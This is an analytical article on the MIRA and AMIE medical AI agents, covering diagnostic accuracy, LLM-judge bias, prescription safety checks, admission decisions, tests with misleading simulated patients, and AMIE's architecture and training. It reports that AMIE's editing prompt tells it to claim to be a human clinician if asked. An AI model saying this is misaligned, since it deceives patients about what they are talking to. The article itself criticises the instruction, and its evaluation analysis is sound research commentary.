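Against the board-certified cohort, MIRA led in seven diseases and tied in pancreatic cancer. Only pancreatitis had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.039. Running eight tests makes a low p-value by chance more likely, so the team applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. This raised the pancreatitis value to 0.31, leaving no significant difference in any single disease. Against the mixed-experience cohort, the difference in pancreatitis remained significant after correction, at 0.004, and appendicitis narrowly missed the threshold, at 0.055.

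There were too few disagreements in each disease to detect anything but a very large difference, so these results do not show that MIRA and the specialists were equally good at each one. In appendicitis, MIRA was right in all five disagreements, yet the p-value is still 0.0625 before any correction, because five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in sixteen. The evidence supports an overall advantage for MIRA spread over most of the diseases, but does not establish which diseases it is better at.

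Claims about particular diseases call for caution for the same reason. The Decoder cites pancreatic cancer and pneumonia as conditions in which MIRA outperformed doctors. The pneumonia counts give that some support, but in pancreatic cancer MIRA only tied with the specialists and beat the mixed group by one case.

MIRA's accuracy was 88.9% across all 574 cases, including those that no physician in the study worked on. It did best on appendicitis (98.6%) and pancreatitis (92.3%), and much worse on urinary tract infection (77.6%) and pneumonia (72.4%). The overall figure therefore depends on how many cases of each disease were included. Appendicitis makes up a quarter of the cases, while urinary tract infection and pneumonia together make up about a seventh.

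Real emergency departments see a different mix of diseases from the study's. In reply to a referee, the team cited US figures for 2022 to show that most of the study's diseases are common: about 1.66 million emergency visits for urinary tract infection and 1.2 million for pneumonia, compared with around half a million for gallstone disease, 336,000 for diverticular disease and 315,000 for diseases of the pancreas. MIRA was least accurate on the two most frequent, urinary tract infection and pneumonia, so its accuracy would probably fall below 88% with a realistic mix. It might still outperform physicians, because they also did poorly on those two diseases and MIRA was usually right when they disagreed.

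### A language model as examiner

MIRA and the physicians wrote their diagnoses as free text, so the team used an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a human, to decide whether each answer matched the recorded diagnosis. One answer, for example, was "complicated appendicitis with local peritonitis and perforation", where the record says "appendicitis". For each case, the judge received the recorded diagnosis, the answer, and a matching criterion such as "appendicitis", and returned a yes or no with its reasoning.

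The instructions make the judge lenient about detail. In one example in the prompt, "choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis" (a stone in the bile duct, perhaps with an inflamed gallbladder) counts as a correct answer for acute cholecystitis. In another, appendicitis counts as correct whether or not the answer gets a complication right. The accuracy figures therefore measure whether MIRA or a physician found the right disease, but not whether the answer described its severity, which can determine how urgently a surgeon operates.

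A referee objected that the study's judges ran on GPT-4o, the same model family as MIRA. Language models may rate answers more highly when they are phrased like their own, which the referee called "style-matching bias". If so, the judge might pass a doubtful diagnosis from MIRA and fail an equally doubtful one that a doctor had typed in shorthand. The referee proposed that board-certified clinicians rescore a random 10 to 20% of the cases, or that the team use another company's model as the judge.

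To check the judge's verdicts on diagnoses, the team had a board-certified physician review a sample. The reviewer and the judge agreed on 96.5% of the sample, with 95.2% agreement on MIRA's diagnoses and 97.9% on the physicians'. High agreement does not rule out bias, because the errors could all favour one side. The errors can be worked out from the published percentages, which fit a sample of 200 diagnoses with seven disagreements, five on MIRA's answers and two on the physicians'. Of MIRA's answers, the judge failed three that the reviewer accepted and passed two that the reviewer rejected. It made one error of each kind on the physicians' answers, so if anything it was slightly too hard on MIRA.

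For 37 patients, the reviewer checked both MIRA's diagnosis and a physician's. The judge and the reviewer agreed on both diagnoses for 34 of them, differed only on MIRA's for two, and differed only on the physician's for one. These numbers are small, but a bias large enough to create a lead of 30 cases in 311 would very probably have shown up in the larger sample. Diagnosis is also the task in which style should matter least, because the judge only has to recognise the name of a disease.

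Language models also helped to score the orders for drugs and procedures, and physicians checked that scoring too. They agreed with the model on 454 of 466 standardised drug entries (97.4%), on all 17 matched procedures in one sample, and on 242 of 256 judgements about whether a prescription followed guidelines (94.5%), which leave more room for interpretation. Laboratory tests, cultures and imaging needed no judge because software could compare the coded orders directly.

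### Clear diagnoses from one hospital

One referee objected that every patient in the set had a known diagnosis and that the team had removed ambiguous cases, although real medicine is often ambiguous. The team replied that it had removed cases only because data were missing from the database, never because the diagnosis was difficult. Patients with vague complaints stayed in, many had several other illnesses, and some records had gaps in the laboratory results. Another referee repeated the objection in the second round, and the team gave much the same answer.

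The reply is convincing for the 26 cases that the reviewers dropped by hand, but less so for the selection as a whole, because the team also left out hospital stays in which the diagnosis emerged only days later. Some of those patients must have been hard to diagnose. The first referee had also asked the team to run MIRA on a sample of excluded cases to see how it fails. The team declined, arguing that nobody can fairly be marked on a case that lacks the essential evidence. That is a good reason to keep such cases out of the accuracy score but a poor one for not examining them, since a hospital would want to know whether MIRA reports that it cannot tell or confidently names a disease anyway.

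Every patient in the set also had one of eight serious diseases, so a mistake meant missing that disease, usually by naming another. An emergency doctor must also recognise when a patient with stomach pain has none of these diseases. The accuracy figures don't measure how often MIRA would diagnose appendicitis in such a patient, a mistake that can lead to an unnecessary operation.

All the cases come from one academic hospital in Boston. A referee noted that few American centres perform as many Whipple procedures, major operations to remove the head of the pancreas, as the patient records showed. The team replied that pancreatic cancer accounts for only 4% of the cases and that the other diseases are common everywhere. This settles the point about the Whipple procedure, but a common disease can still look different in another hospital's records, because staff there may order different tests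 and write different notes.

In the second round of review, a referee suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, especially from outside MIMIC-IV. The referee reasoned that the LLM judge agreed so well with physicians that this would take no more of the doctors' time. The team declined, saying that its 574 cases already exceeded the 159 in Google's first AMIE study and that it would release its code so that others could run larger tests. The referee accepted this as reasonable. But the suggestion was also about where the cases came from. Even a hundred cases from a different hospital would start to show whether the result holds elsewhere, whereas more cases from Boston would narrow the margin of error.

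### The recorded diagnosis as the right answer

The hospital's discharge diagnosis may rest on scans, operations or laboratory results from later in the stay, so a referee argued that it is an imperfect standard for a decision in the emergency department. The referee asked for a panel of independent emergency physicians to agree on a diagnosis from the initial data alone. The team had one board-certified physician with emergency experience review 90 of the 311 shared cases using the information available at presentation, who agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90.

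A single reviewer provides weaker evidence than a panel, and if the reviewer already knew the recorded diagnosis, it would have been easy to agree with. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that many of the reference diagnoses were wrong or impossible to reach on the first day.

Given this result, it is surprising that the board-certified cohort missed the recorded diagnosis in 22% of the shared cases. The most likely explanation is that the reviewer saw the history, examination and test results together, whereas the four physicians had to request each item and could fail to ask for the one that mattered. If so, much of the physicians' shortfall came from gathering information rather than interpreting it. MIRA ordered more blood tests than either group of doctors, which may explain part of its lead.

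MIRA's lead over the physicians may come from requesting more test results. In Google's first AMIE study, AMIE did about as well with the physicians' conversations as with its own, which suggests that its advantage came from interpreting information rather than gathering it. The Dresden team could run the same experiment by giving MIRA the record of each physician's session, with only the results that the physician had requested, and asking it for a diagnosis. If its accuracy fell to the physicians' level, its lead would come from requesting more results. A hospital could then get much of the benefit from a simple checklist that reminds doctors which tests they have not ordered.

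### Whether GPT-4o had already seen the records

MIMIC-IV covers patients from 2008 to 2019, and researchers around the world use it. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, so a referee asked for the warning that it could include the database. If a patient's discharge letter was in the training data, the model's diagnosis might come partly from that letter instead of from reasoning about the case. This problem, called contamination, affects many language model tests that use public data.

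Researchers must register, complete training and sign a data use agreement before they can download the records. As the team argued, these rules make it less likely that the whole database ended up in GPT-4o's training data. They do less to keep out copies posted in breach of the agreement or extracts in published papers.

Any contamination would have raised only MIRA's score and widened the gap, since the physicians had certainly not memorised the Boston records. The team therefore could not answer this objection by saying that MIRA and the physicians had the same easy task, as it could when critics said that the simulated patient was too orderly or the cases too clear.

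MIRA's errors suggest that it had not memorised the discharge letters wholesale, though they don't rule out partial recall in some cases. A model that had memorised the letters should do well on every disease, yet MIRA missed more than a quarter of the pneumonia cases and more than a fifth of the urinary tract infections. Records that no outside researcher has ever had access to, or that date from after GPT-4o's training, would provide a much better test of recall. Using such records from another hospital would also deal with the objection that all the cases came from Boston.

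## MIRA's safety checks and its behaviour with misleading patients

A doctor who makes the right diagnosis can still harm the patient, for instance by prescribing a drug the patient is allergic to or sending home someone who needs a hospital bed. The first version of the MIRA manuscript did not measure such mistakes. One referee pointed out that its main results did not account for drug interactions, kidney function or radiation. Two others asked about patients who do not need admission, and one of them also asked how MIRA performs with patients who speak another language or behave differently. The Dresden team added three experiments in response.

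### The prescription review

A board-certified physician checked MIRA's drug orders for 56 patients, using each patient's full record. The 468 entries included both home medicines and new drugs. According to the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the physician looked for six kinds of problem: dangerous drug interactions, doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function, drugs the patient was allergic to, drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm, unsafe opioid orders and duplicates. An opioid order was suspect if the daily dose exceeded the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine, or if the patient also received a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can slow breathing further.

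The reviewer found some duplicates and unclear instructions but none of the other five problems. This is encouraging, but 56 patients are too few to rule out uncommon mistakes. If MIRA made an allergy mistake in 6% of patients, a sample of 56 would still contain none about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker still for mistakes that are possible only in some patients, such as a dose too high for someone with poor kidney function. The check also covered only MIRA's orders, so it cannot show whether MIRA prescribes more safely than doctors.

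The reviewer also judged whether MIRA had filled in each part of an order correctly. The supplementary information of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* lists one error in the written dosage instructions, 11 in the numerical dose, 8 in its unit, 15 in the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) and 7 in the timing fields. Some entries may have had more than one of these 42 errors, so between 15 and 42 of the 468 entries (3% to 9%) contained at least one.

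MIRA therefore made more mistakes in the separate fields than in the written instructions. In one of its medication lists, which the team published unaltered except for the drug names, the written instruction for one drug is 6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening and 4 mg at bedtime, but the fields contain only 6 mg once a day. A nurse who read the text would give 14 mg a day, while a dispensing system that used only the fields would supply 6 mg.

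The team describes three cases that the reviewer flagged as duplication:

- MIRA prescribed ondansetron, a drug against nausea, twice for the same patient.
- It gave a patient with pulmonary embolism both warfarin and enoxaparin, two drugs that prevent clotting. Doctors combine them on purpose at first, because warfarin takes days to work, but MIRA did not write that enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. Continuing both for too long raises the risk of bleeding.
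- A patient with diabetes had a potassium level of 7.0, far above the normal maximum of 5.4 and high enough to endanger the heart. MIRA listed the patient's usual short-acting and long-acting insulin and added a single dose of 10 units into a vein, with sugar solution. Insulin moves potassium from the blood into the cells, and the sugar keeps blood glucose from falling too low. The treatment was reasonable, but the reviewer wanted clearer instructions, presumably so that nobody would confuse the emergency dose with the regular ones.

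Only the ondansetron order is a plain duplicate. In the other two cases MIRA chose a sensible treatment but explained it poorly, and the order form may be part of the reason. It has fields for dose, interval, frequency and route but none to give a stop date or mark an order as a single dose, so MIRA could only have put these in the free text. The team argues that doctors on the ward would normally decide when to stop enoxaparin. They probably would, but an order with an end date is safer because it doesn't depend on somebody else noticing the omission.

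The referee had also asked about radiation, and the team replied that MIRA did not order two CT scans of the same body region for any of the 574 patients. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the Plan tool's instructions rule out repeating a step and the simulator returns only the earliest result anyway.

### The wider review and the duplication rates

In the second round of review, a referee called safety testing on about 56 cases "limited" for an autonomous agent. The team then extended its analysis to the 311 cases that MIRA shared with the physicians. A physician examined every drug ordered by MIRA or either cohort that was not on the patient's home medication list. Among the drugs started for new problems, such as abnormal potassium or constipation, the physician found no clear errors by any group.

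A few orders were unnecessary in hindsight. Most were antibiotics for patients with pulmonary embolism (four of MIRA's patients and two of the mixed-experience cohort's). These patients probably had lung tissue damaged by the blocked vessel, along with signs such as cough and fever that also suggest infection. The team considers the antibiotics a defensible precaution.

The referee accepted that the safety evaluation now covered the full cohort, but the team describes checking kidney doses, allergies and opioids only for the original 56 patients. In the wider analysis, the team mainly checked whether the added drugs were appropriate and how often a drug appeared twice, which does little to reduce the uncertainty about rare but dangerous prescriptions.

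Duplicates made up 4.6% of MIRA's medication entries, compared with 6.8% for the board-certified cohort and 0.7% for the mixed-experience cohort. The team stresses that MIRA's rate was lower than the board-certified physicians' and about half the 9% that a Swedish study found on printed pharmacy lists. But it was more than six times the mixed-experience cohort's rate. MIRA wrote out almost every home medicine, while the physicians often just wrote "continue home medications", so MIRA entered far more drugs. It may therefore have produced more duplicates per patient than the board-certified physicians, despite its lower rate.

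The two reviews are also hard to reconcile. The 468 entries in the smaller review should have contained about 22 duplicates at a rate of 4.6%, but the team describes three cases. The reviews may have defined duplicates differently, or most duplicates may have come from a few patients with long medication lists. A hospital would need to know which explanation is right, because a double dose matters much more than a harmless repeated entry.

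Physicians who reviewed MIRA's orders found no severe errors of the kinds they looked for. This is a narrower finding than EKFZ for Digital Health's announcement that MIRA had made "safe treatment decisions" in the simulations.

### Deciding who can go home

MIMIC-IV lacks the history and examination findings of patients who went home directly from the emergency department, so the team constructed cases to test admission decisions. It used ten MIMIC-IV cases each of pulmonary embolism and pneumonia as templates and made four variants of each template. Under a board-certified physician's supervision, the team adapted the histories, vital signs, test results and medicines, and decided whether each patient needed admission.

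Doctors use simple scores when deciding whether to admit patients with pneumonia or pulmonary embolism. CURB-65, for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. sPESI, for pulmonary embolism, uses age, cancer, chronic heart or lung disease, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. MIRA was not given either score. It had to diagnose the patient, then choose between admission and discharge and give its reasons.

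The team notes that MIRA justified its decisions without instructions to use CURB-65 or sPESI. But the description of the CloseCase tool contains a general instruction to include clinical scores whenever possible, with a sepsis score as an example.

| | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Needed admission, and MIRA admitted them | 20 | 18 |
| Needed admission, but MIRA sent them home | 0 | 0 |
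| Could go home, and MIRA sent them home | 14 | 19 |
| Could go home, but MIRA admitted them | 6 | 3 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients needing admission whom MIRA admitted. Specificity is the share of patients fit to go home whom it sent home.

- Pulmonary embolism: sensitivity 20/20 = 100%, specificity 14/20 = 70%
- Pneumonia: sensitivity 18/18 = 100%, specificity 19/22 = 86%

MIRA achieved perfect sensitivity without simply admitting everybody. It sent home 33 patients and was right about all of them. Its nine errors were all unnecessary admissions, which are safer than wrongly sending patients home but take up beds and expose patients to hospital infections. The team reports this test only for MIRA, so it is unclear whether doctors would have admitted fewer of these patients.

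MIRA could still miss some patients, even though it missed none of these 20. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in 20 cases is (1 − *m*)²⁰. A system that wrongly sent home one seriously ill patient in ten would therefore have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of passing this test. The chance falls to 2.5% at a miss rate of 16.8%, so the exact 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 83.2% to 100%. Pooling both diseases gives zero misses in 38 patients, which is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%.

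The evidence is weaker still because the four variants of each template resemble one another. If MIRA always treated variants of a template alike, the 20 patients with pulmonary embolism who needed admission would count as at most ten independent cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 31%. The team tried to allow for this similarity with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data and recalculates the result. This gave an interval for sensitivity of 100% to 100%. The interval has no width because resampling data without a miss can never produce one, so it does not show that the true sensitivity is certain to be 100%.

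The test shows that MIRA can tell sicker patients from healthier ones when both have the same disease. It is less informative about borderline patients if most of the constructed cases fell clearly on one side of the scores. Like the main set, it left out people who have similar symptoms but none of the diseases studied.

### Patients who mislead

For the third experiment, the team gave the patient agent an extra instruction and tested whether MIRA still found the right disease. The team ran 80 cases, ten for each disease, with each of six instructions, for 480 runs in all. In one version, the patient keeps mentioning a friend with similar symptoms who turned out to have cancer. In others, the patient insists on being healthy, is terrified of a fatal diagnosis, speaks only French, speaks only German, or claims to be of a different sex from the one in the record.

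Without these instructions, MIRA diagnosed 75 of the 80 patients (94%) correctly. The table shows how many diagnoses changed under each instruction. "Lost" means MIRA was right without the instruction and wrong with it, and "gained" means the opposite.

| Instruction | Correct out of 80 | Lost | Gained | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sex | 67 (84%) | 9 | 1 | −10.0 (−17.5 to −2.5) |
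| Insists on being healthy | 69 (86%) | 8 | 2 | −7.5 (−15.0 to 0.0) |
| Friend with cancer | 70 (88%) | 7 | 2 | −6.2 (−13.8 to 1.2) |
| French only | 70 (88%) | 6 | 1 | −6.2 (−12.5 to 0.0) |
| German only | 71 (89%) | 7 | 3 | −5.0 (−12.5 to 2.5) |
| Anxiety | 74 (92%) | 4 | 3 | −1.2 (−7.5 to 5.0) |

Accuracy fell in all six versions, but no fall was statistically significant after the Holm correction for six comparisons. The change of sex had the largest effect, raising the number of wrong diagnoses from 5 to 13. Nine diagnoses went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right, which gives a p-value of 0.021 on McNemar's test and 0.129 after correction.

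The team concluded that MIRA's performance "remained stable". When a referee worried that the simulated patient gave too perfect a medical history, the team also cited this experiment and wrote that it had seen no loss of performance. But a non-significant result shows stability only if the test was likely to detect a fall that matters, and this test was likely to detect only very large falls. None of the six results could be significant after correction unless the runs under at least one instruction showed eight losses and no gains, an observed fall of ten percentage points, or more losses if there were any gains. The test would probably have missed a true fall in accuracy of seven points, which in a hospital would mean seven more wrong diagnoses per hundred patients.

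The confidence intervals are more informative than the corrected p-values. The interval for a change of sex excludes zero, although it is not corrected for the six comparisons. The intervals for denial and French include zero, but also falls of 15 and 12.5 points respectively.

The table may also overstate the harm. MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of all 574 cases correctly, which is equivalent to about 71 out of 80. Its score should have been slightly lower on an equal mix of the eight diseases, which gives more weight to pneumonia and urinary tract infection, but it got 75 of the 80 cases right in the unaltered runs. The 80 patients may have been easier than average, in which case the misleading instructions did real damage. Or MIRA may have been lucky in the unaltered runs, in which case its accuracy would have dropped somewhat on any second attempt. The 12 gains suggest that luck played some part,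 because a misleading instruction is unlikely to help and language models often answer differently when they repeat a task.

Running the same 80 cases again without any extra instruction would show how much MIRA's answers vary by chance. Testing roughly 370 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall after correction, if the true losses and gains are close to the average in the table. The team already had 574 cases, and these runs needed no physicians.

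MIRA's accuracy fell mainly in a few diseases. It correctly diagnosed every patient with appendicitis or pancreatic cancer in all six versions. For cholecystitis, correct diagnoses fell from ten out of ten to six when the patient talked about a friend's cancer. For pancreatitis, they fell from ten to seven when the patient's sex was changed. Ten patients per disease are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger test could start with these two combinations.

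The change of sex is hard to interpret as a test of prejudice, because a patient's sex is relevant to diagnosis. Urinary tract infections and gallstones, for example, are more common in women. The patient agent had to ignore anything in its history that contradicted its new sex, but the scans and examination findings presumably still came from the original patient. A CT report describing a prostate in a patient who claims to be a woman would confuse a careful doctor too. Some of the lost diagnoses may therefore reflect contradictory records rather than bias against men or women.

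Most of the instructions changed how patients talked and what they believed, but left their documented symptoms unchanged. A patient who insisted on being healthy still answered MIRA's questions from the same history. None of the instructions made the patient forget a medicine or mix up dates, and the team suggests that other researchers use its code to add such omissions and inconsistencies. It remains unclear how much a difficult history would reduce MIRA's lead over doctors, because the study did not include such tests or have physicians face the same misleading patients.

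### Proposed safeguards

The team does not recommend letting MIRA treat patients unsupervised. It suggests that a physician review each pending order, correct it if necessary and approve it with a click. A second agent that checks prescriptions could also look up the patient's kidney function before accepting a drug that can damage the kidneys. Besides a time lock on repeat orders, the software could warn when two orders contain the same ingredient. One outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) also wants health professionals to make the final decision.

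The team did not test any of these safeguards, so the study measured MIRA's errors without them and does not show how many errors they would catch.

The three flagged cases suggest that the simpler rules would have mixed results. A warning about identical ingredients should catch the second ondansetron order, but it would miss the problem with warfarin and enoxaparin because they are different drugs. That patient needed both for a few days, so a required stop date would work better. In the patient with high potassium, a time lock on repeat insulin orders could delay urgent treatment unless a doctor could override it.

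Physician approval could catch all three problems, but only if the physician reads the orders closely. The 56 reviewed patients had about eight entries each, nearly all of them correct. People who check long lists of mostly correct items tend to pay less attention over time. The team could measure this by planting errors in MIRA's orders and counting how many of them physicians catch before approving the orders.

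The team also proposes reversing the roles, so that the doctor places the orders and MIRA checks them. MIRA could suggest a missing blood test or flag a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys, and the doctor would accept or reject the suggestion. In its reply to the referees, the team compares this with a tool from OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health, which already flags possible problems in real clinics and leaves every decision to the clinician. In this role MIRA could not prescribe a wrong drug by itself, but false alarms would be a new risk, since doctors who see too many may start to ignore important warnings.

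## How AMIE plans care over several visits

MIRA's work ends when it admits a patient or sends them home. AMIE has to look after the same patient over three visits, so it must keep track of what the patient said, take in new test results and change the plan if a treatment fails. It also has to reply quickly because it talks to patients in a live chat. Google's team therefore split the work between two agents. The Dialogue Agent answers the patient within seconds. The Mx Agent (short for management) takes more than a minute to search clinical guidelines and write a plan while the conversation continues.

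Palepu and colleagues compare the Dialogue Agent to fast, intuitive thinking and the Mx Agent to slow, deliberate thinking, the two kinds that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. The comparison is loose, because both agents run on Google's Gemini models and the Dialogue Agent also drafts and revises before it replies. The main practical difference is that the Mx Agent is given far more text and more time to process it.

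### One turn of the conversation

When the patient sends a message, the Dialogue Agent calls its language model three times. In the first call, the model lists up to five things to do next, such as asking about family history, or explains why the visit can end. In the second, it writes a reply with at most two or three questions. In the third, it edits the reply to remove repeated questions and anything that contradicts what the patient has said, but it is not allowed to add new medical advice. The team published the instructions for each call in the paper's supplementary information.

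The editing instructions also tell AMIE to say that it is a human clinician if asked. The team presumably included this so the patient actors could not tell AMIE from the physicians. A system for real patients would need to be told to say that it is an AI.

Each call receives the conversation so far and a set of notes, which the team calls the agent state. The notes contain a patient summary, the likely diagnoses and the latest plan from the Mx Agent. The summary has ten fields, including separate ones for symptoms the patient has confirmed and symptoms they have denied.

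In the peer review file, a referee asked whether the notes could fall behind the conversation, and Palepu and colleagues answered that only the plan can. The Dialogue Agent updates the summary and the diagnoses itself, but it gets a new plan only every few turns and keeps talking to the patient while it waits. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy while the Mx Agent is working, the next plan to arrive might still include penicillin, although the Dialogue Agent has access to the allergy in the conversation.

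The authors accepted this delay so that AMIE could reply quickly. They said that the plan stays the same in most turns and that the Dialogue Agent can depart from it. After the visit, the Mx Agent writes a final plan from the whole conversation, and AMIE uses that plan to fill in the questionnaire that the specialists grade. The delay therefore should not make the graded plan out of date, but it could affect the advice the patient gets during the chat.

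### One visit and the handover to the next

At the first visit, AMIE knows nothing about the patient. It takes a history, explains its recommendations and checks that the patient has no unanswered questions before it ends the chat. The plan has three lists, sorted by when things should happen:

- questions and simple checks for the visit itself, such as taking a temperature at home
- tests to do before the next visit, such as blood tests or scans
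- treatments, referrals and advice to start before the next visit

A language model does not retain information about a patient between sessions, so the software has to supply it again. At a follow-up visit, AMIE receives its notes, the earlier conversations and any new test results or reports on treatment. The Dialogue Agent gets new instructions to discuss the results, ask what has changed and explain any change in treatment. The Mx Agent also receives its earlier plans and has to follow up on them.

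### Choosing and reading guidelines

The Mx Agent can draw on 627 guidelines, 527 from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. Together they contain about 10.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Gemini can process up to two million tokens at once, a limit called its context window, so the Mx Agent has to select from the guidelines.

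To make the guidelines searchable, the team had a language model write a title and an abstract for each one. Another model turned these into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each patient's case, the Mx Agent writes up to five search queries, meant to cover likely and unlikely diagnoses, existing illnesses and possible drug interactions. The software ranks each publisher's guidelines separately, then takes the best remaining one from each publisher in turn until it reaches 256,000 tokens, which is six guidelines on average.

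The Mx Agent gets its six guidelines in full, often 30 to 50 pages each. Many systems instead cut documents into short passages and give the model only the ones that match a query. That is faster, but it can separate a recommendation from an exception several pages later. Having the full text helps most with patients who have several diseases, because the model can compare the advice for each disease before it recommends a treatment.

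While the search runs, the Mx Agent writes four draft plans without seeing any guidelines, which takes about 30 seconds. Its first ideas therefore come from the model's general medical knowledge. It then spends about 50 seconds merging the drafts into one plan, using the guidelines to correct and extend them. The total is about 80 seconds, longer than the team's target of one minute.

### How the software enforces structure and citations

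A language model writes one token at a time, and the team's software blocks any token that would break a fixed template, a technique called constrained decoding. The template requires an analysis of the patient, then a list of goals, then the three lists of the plan. Each item in the plan has a field for its text and a field for citations.

The citation field accepts only the identification codes of guidelines that the search has just retrieved. Like MIRA's menus of tests, this restriction prevents invented entries but not wrong ones, so the Mx Agent can still cite a real guideline that does not support its recommendation. The team reviewed two sample cases that it shared with the referees and found that, in one, the cited guidelines did not support some items in AMIE's plan. The codes also refer to whole documents, so a doctor checking a recommendation may have to search dozens of pages.

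### A plan for a suspected adrenal tumour

The supplementary information contains a full plan for Gurmeet, a fictional patient with an undiagnosed pheochromocytoma, an adrenal tumour whose hormones raise blood pressure. Headaches, sweating and high blood pressure are strong clues early in the case.

Under the plan, the doctor should use the visit to ask about the headaches and other typical symptoms, review Gurmeet's medicines, and have heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure in both arms measured. The doctor should then order a heart tracing, general blood tests, kidney tests, and blood and urine tests for metanephrines, which are breakdown products of the tumour's hormones. Gurmeet should have a CT or MRI scan of the abdomen only if the early tests suggest the tumour. Meanwhile, Gurmeet should eat less salt, take paracetamol for the headaches, monitor blood pressure at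 home and come back in one to two weeks. If the tests confirm the tumour, the doctor should refer Gurmeet to an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist) and a surgeon.

The plan gets the main decision right, because the metanephrine tests are the ones that can reveal the tumour. Ten of its 14 items cite at least one guideline, and the other four are routine, such as asking about the headaches and booking a follow-up.

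The referee who called the case contrived also compared the plan with the BMJ guideline and found two omissions. The plan leaves out the possibility that Gurmeet is in a hypertensive crisis (blood pressure high enough to damage organs). It also leaves out genetic testing after the diagnosis, which matters because many of these tumours run in families.

Palepu and colleagues agreed that genetic testing was missing and added a note to the published plan. In the same note, they conceded that AMIE could have considered a hypertensive crisis explicitly, but pointed out that the plan includes a blood pressure measurement and a review of medicines. They defended the obvious clues by saying that the case tests whether AMIE recognises a rare disease that a doctor must not miss. They also supplied a list of all their scenarios, which shows that Gurmeet's pheochromocytoma case was one of 20 that the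 team used only for development, not one of the 100 in the comparison with physicians. Doctors prepared both sets in the same way.

The lack of a plan for a hypertensive crisis is the more serious of the two omissions, because a crisis needs treatment the same day, while genetic testing can wait until the diagnosis is certain. The plan includes measuring Gurmeet's blood pressure, but not what to do if it is dangerously high. This may be because the team instructed the Mx Agent to plan tests and treatment independently of the results of checks during the visit. The plan does include advice to seek immediate help for severe headaches, palpitations or heavy sweating. But Gurmeet already has headaches and sweating, so it is unclear when this advice applies.

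The missing genetic test also shows a limit of the long context window. The Mx Agent had the BMJ guideline on pheochromocytoma in its context and cited it for five items, but it left out the test, which the referee found in the same guideline.

### Training the Dialogue Agent

The Dialogue Agent is a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that the team fine-tuned, or trained further, on selected examples. AMIE's 2025 diagnosis system used PaLM 2, an older Google model whose context window of about 8,000 tokens was too small for full guidelines or for some longer consultations over several visits.

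Some training examples came from transcripts of real consultations. These were full of interruptions and physical examinations, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, rewrite them as text chats. The team told it to write short messages for the patient and longer, "very empathetic" ones for the doctor. AMIE's warm manner therefore comes partly from these instructions. The rewritten chats also trained AMIE to combine empathy with length, and raters in the 2025 study may have mistaken longer replies for more empathetic ones.

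Few good examples of care over several visits existed, so the team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate them. The model wrote a description of a fictional patient using information from Google Search, then an outline of up to three visits, and then the conversations. It then critiqued and revised each conversation. In one example, the parents of a child called Javier return for a second visit. Blood tests show raised muscle enzymes and the heart tracing is normal, so the doctor suspects a disease of the nerves and muscles and recommends a muscle biopsy. The critique listed the clear explanation as a strength and the lack of detail about the possible diseases as a weakness.

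Gemini 1.5 Pro also screened the simulated conversations, and the team discarded any in which it found invented facts, unsafe advice, poor formatting or an attempt to prescribe medicines. The Mx Agent, however, has instructions to prescribe drugs by name and dose. The Dialogue Agent therefore had to explain prescriptions even though the simulated doctors it learned from did not prescribe.

After this stage, the team used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high score. The scores came from a reward model, which had learned from 4,483 pairs of answers to predict which one a rater would prefer. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 2,440 of the pairs, and the team lists the other 2,043 as human preferences. But in 1,573 of those, all on heart disease or breast cancer, the team counted the specialist's answer as better than AMIE's by default. Only the remaining 470 pairs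 record a person's choice between two replies in a conversation.

The reinforcement stage used only single-visit conversations. AMIE's training for follow-up visits therefore came from the earlier stage, in which it learned to imitate the doctor in the simulated conversations.

### Design tests on 20 scenarios

The team used the 20 development scenarios to choose the Mx Agent's design. Each scenario covers three visits, and the doctors who prepared it wrote a reference plan and listed suitable guidelines for each visit. In these tests, the Mx Agent worked from written case descriptions, without the Dialogue Agent. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared each Mx Agent plan with the reference plan and chose the better one in nine categories, including safety, follow-up and agreement with guidelines.

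With 256,000 tokens of guidelines, the search found more than 90% of the reference guidelines. Gemini chose the Mx Agent's plans over the doctors' in 75% to 95% of comparisons on average, whichever design the team tried. The team did not take this as evidence that the plans were better, because language models tend to favor longer text and text written by language models, so it used the scores only to compare designs. Plans improved when the Mx Agent had guidelines, followed the fixed template and wrote drafts first. They were also better with the guidelines the agent found itself than with only the reference guidelines, which suggests that some of the extra ones were useful.

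Comparing designs with one another removes much of the bias towards machine-written text, since a language model wrote all of the competing plans, but it does not remove the bias towards length. The team noticed that drafting first led to more comprehensive plans, and a judge biased towards length would rate these higher even if the additions were of little use to the patient. Clinicians looked at only five samples before the team settled on the design, so the evidence for drafting first comes mainly from Gemini's evaluations.

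### Base model or added structure

One referee's main question was whether AMIE's ability comes from the underlying Gemini model, the fine-tuning, or the two-agent structure. The answer matters to anyone building a medical system, because fine-tuning and extra agents take a lot of work that a better general model might make unnecessary.

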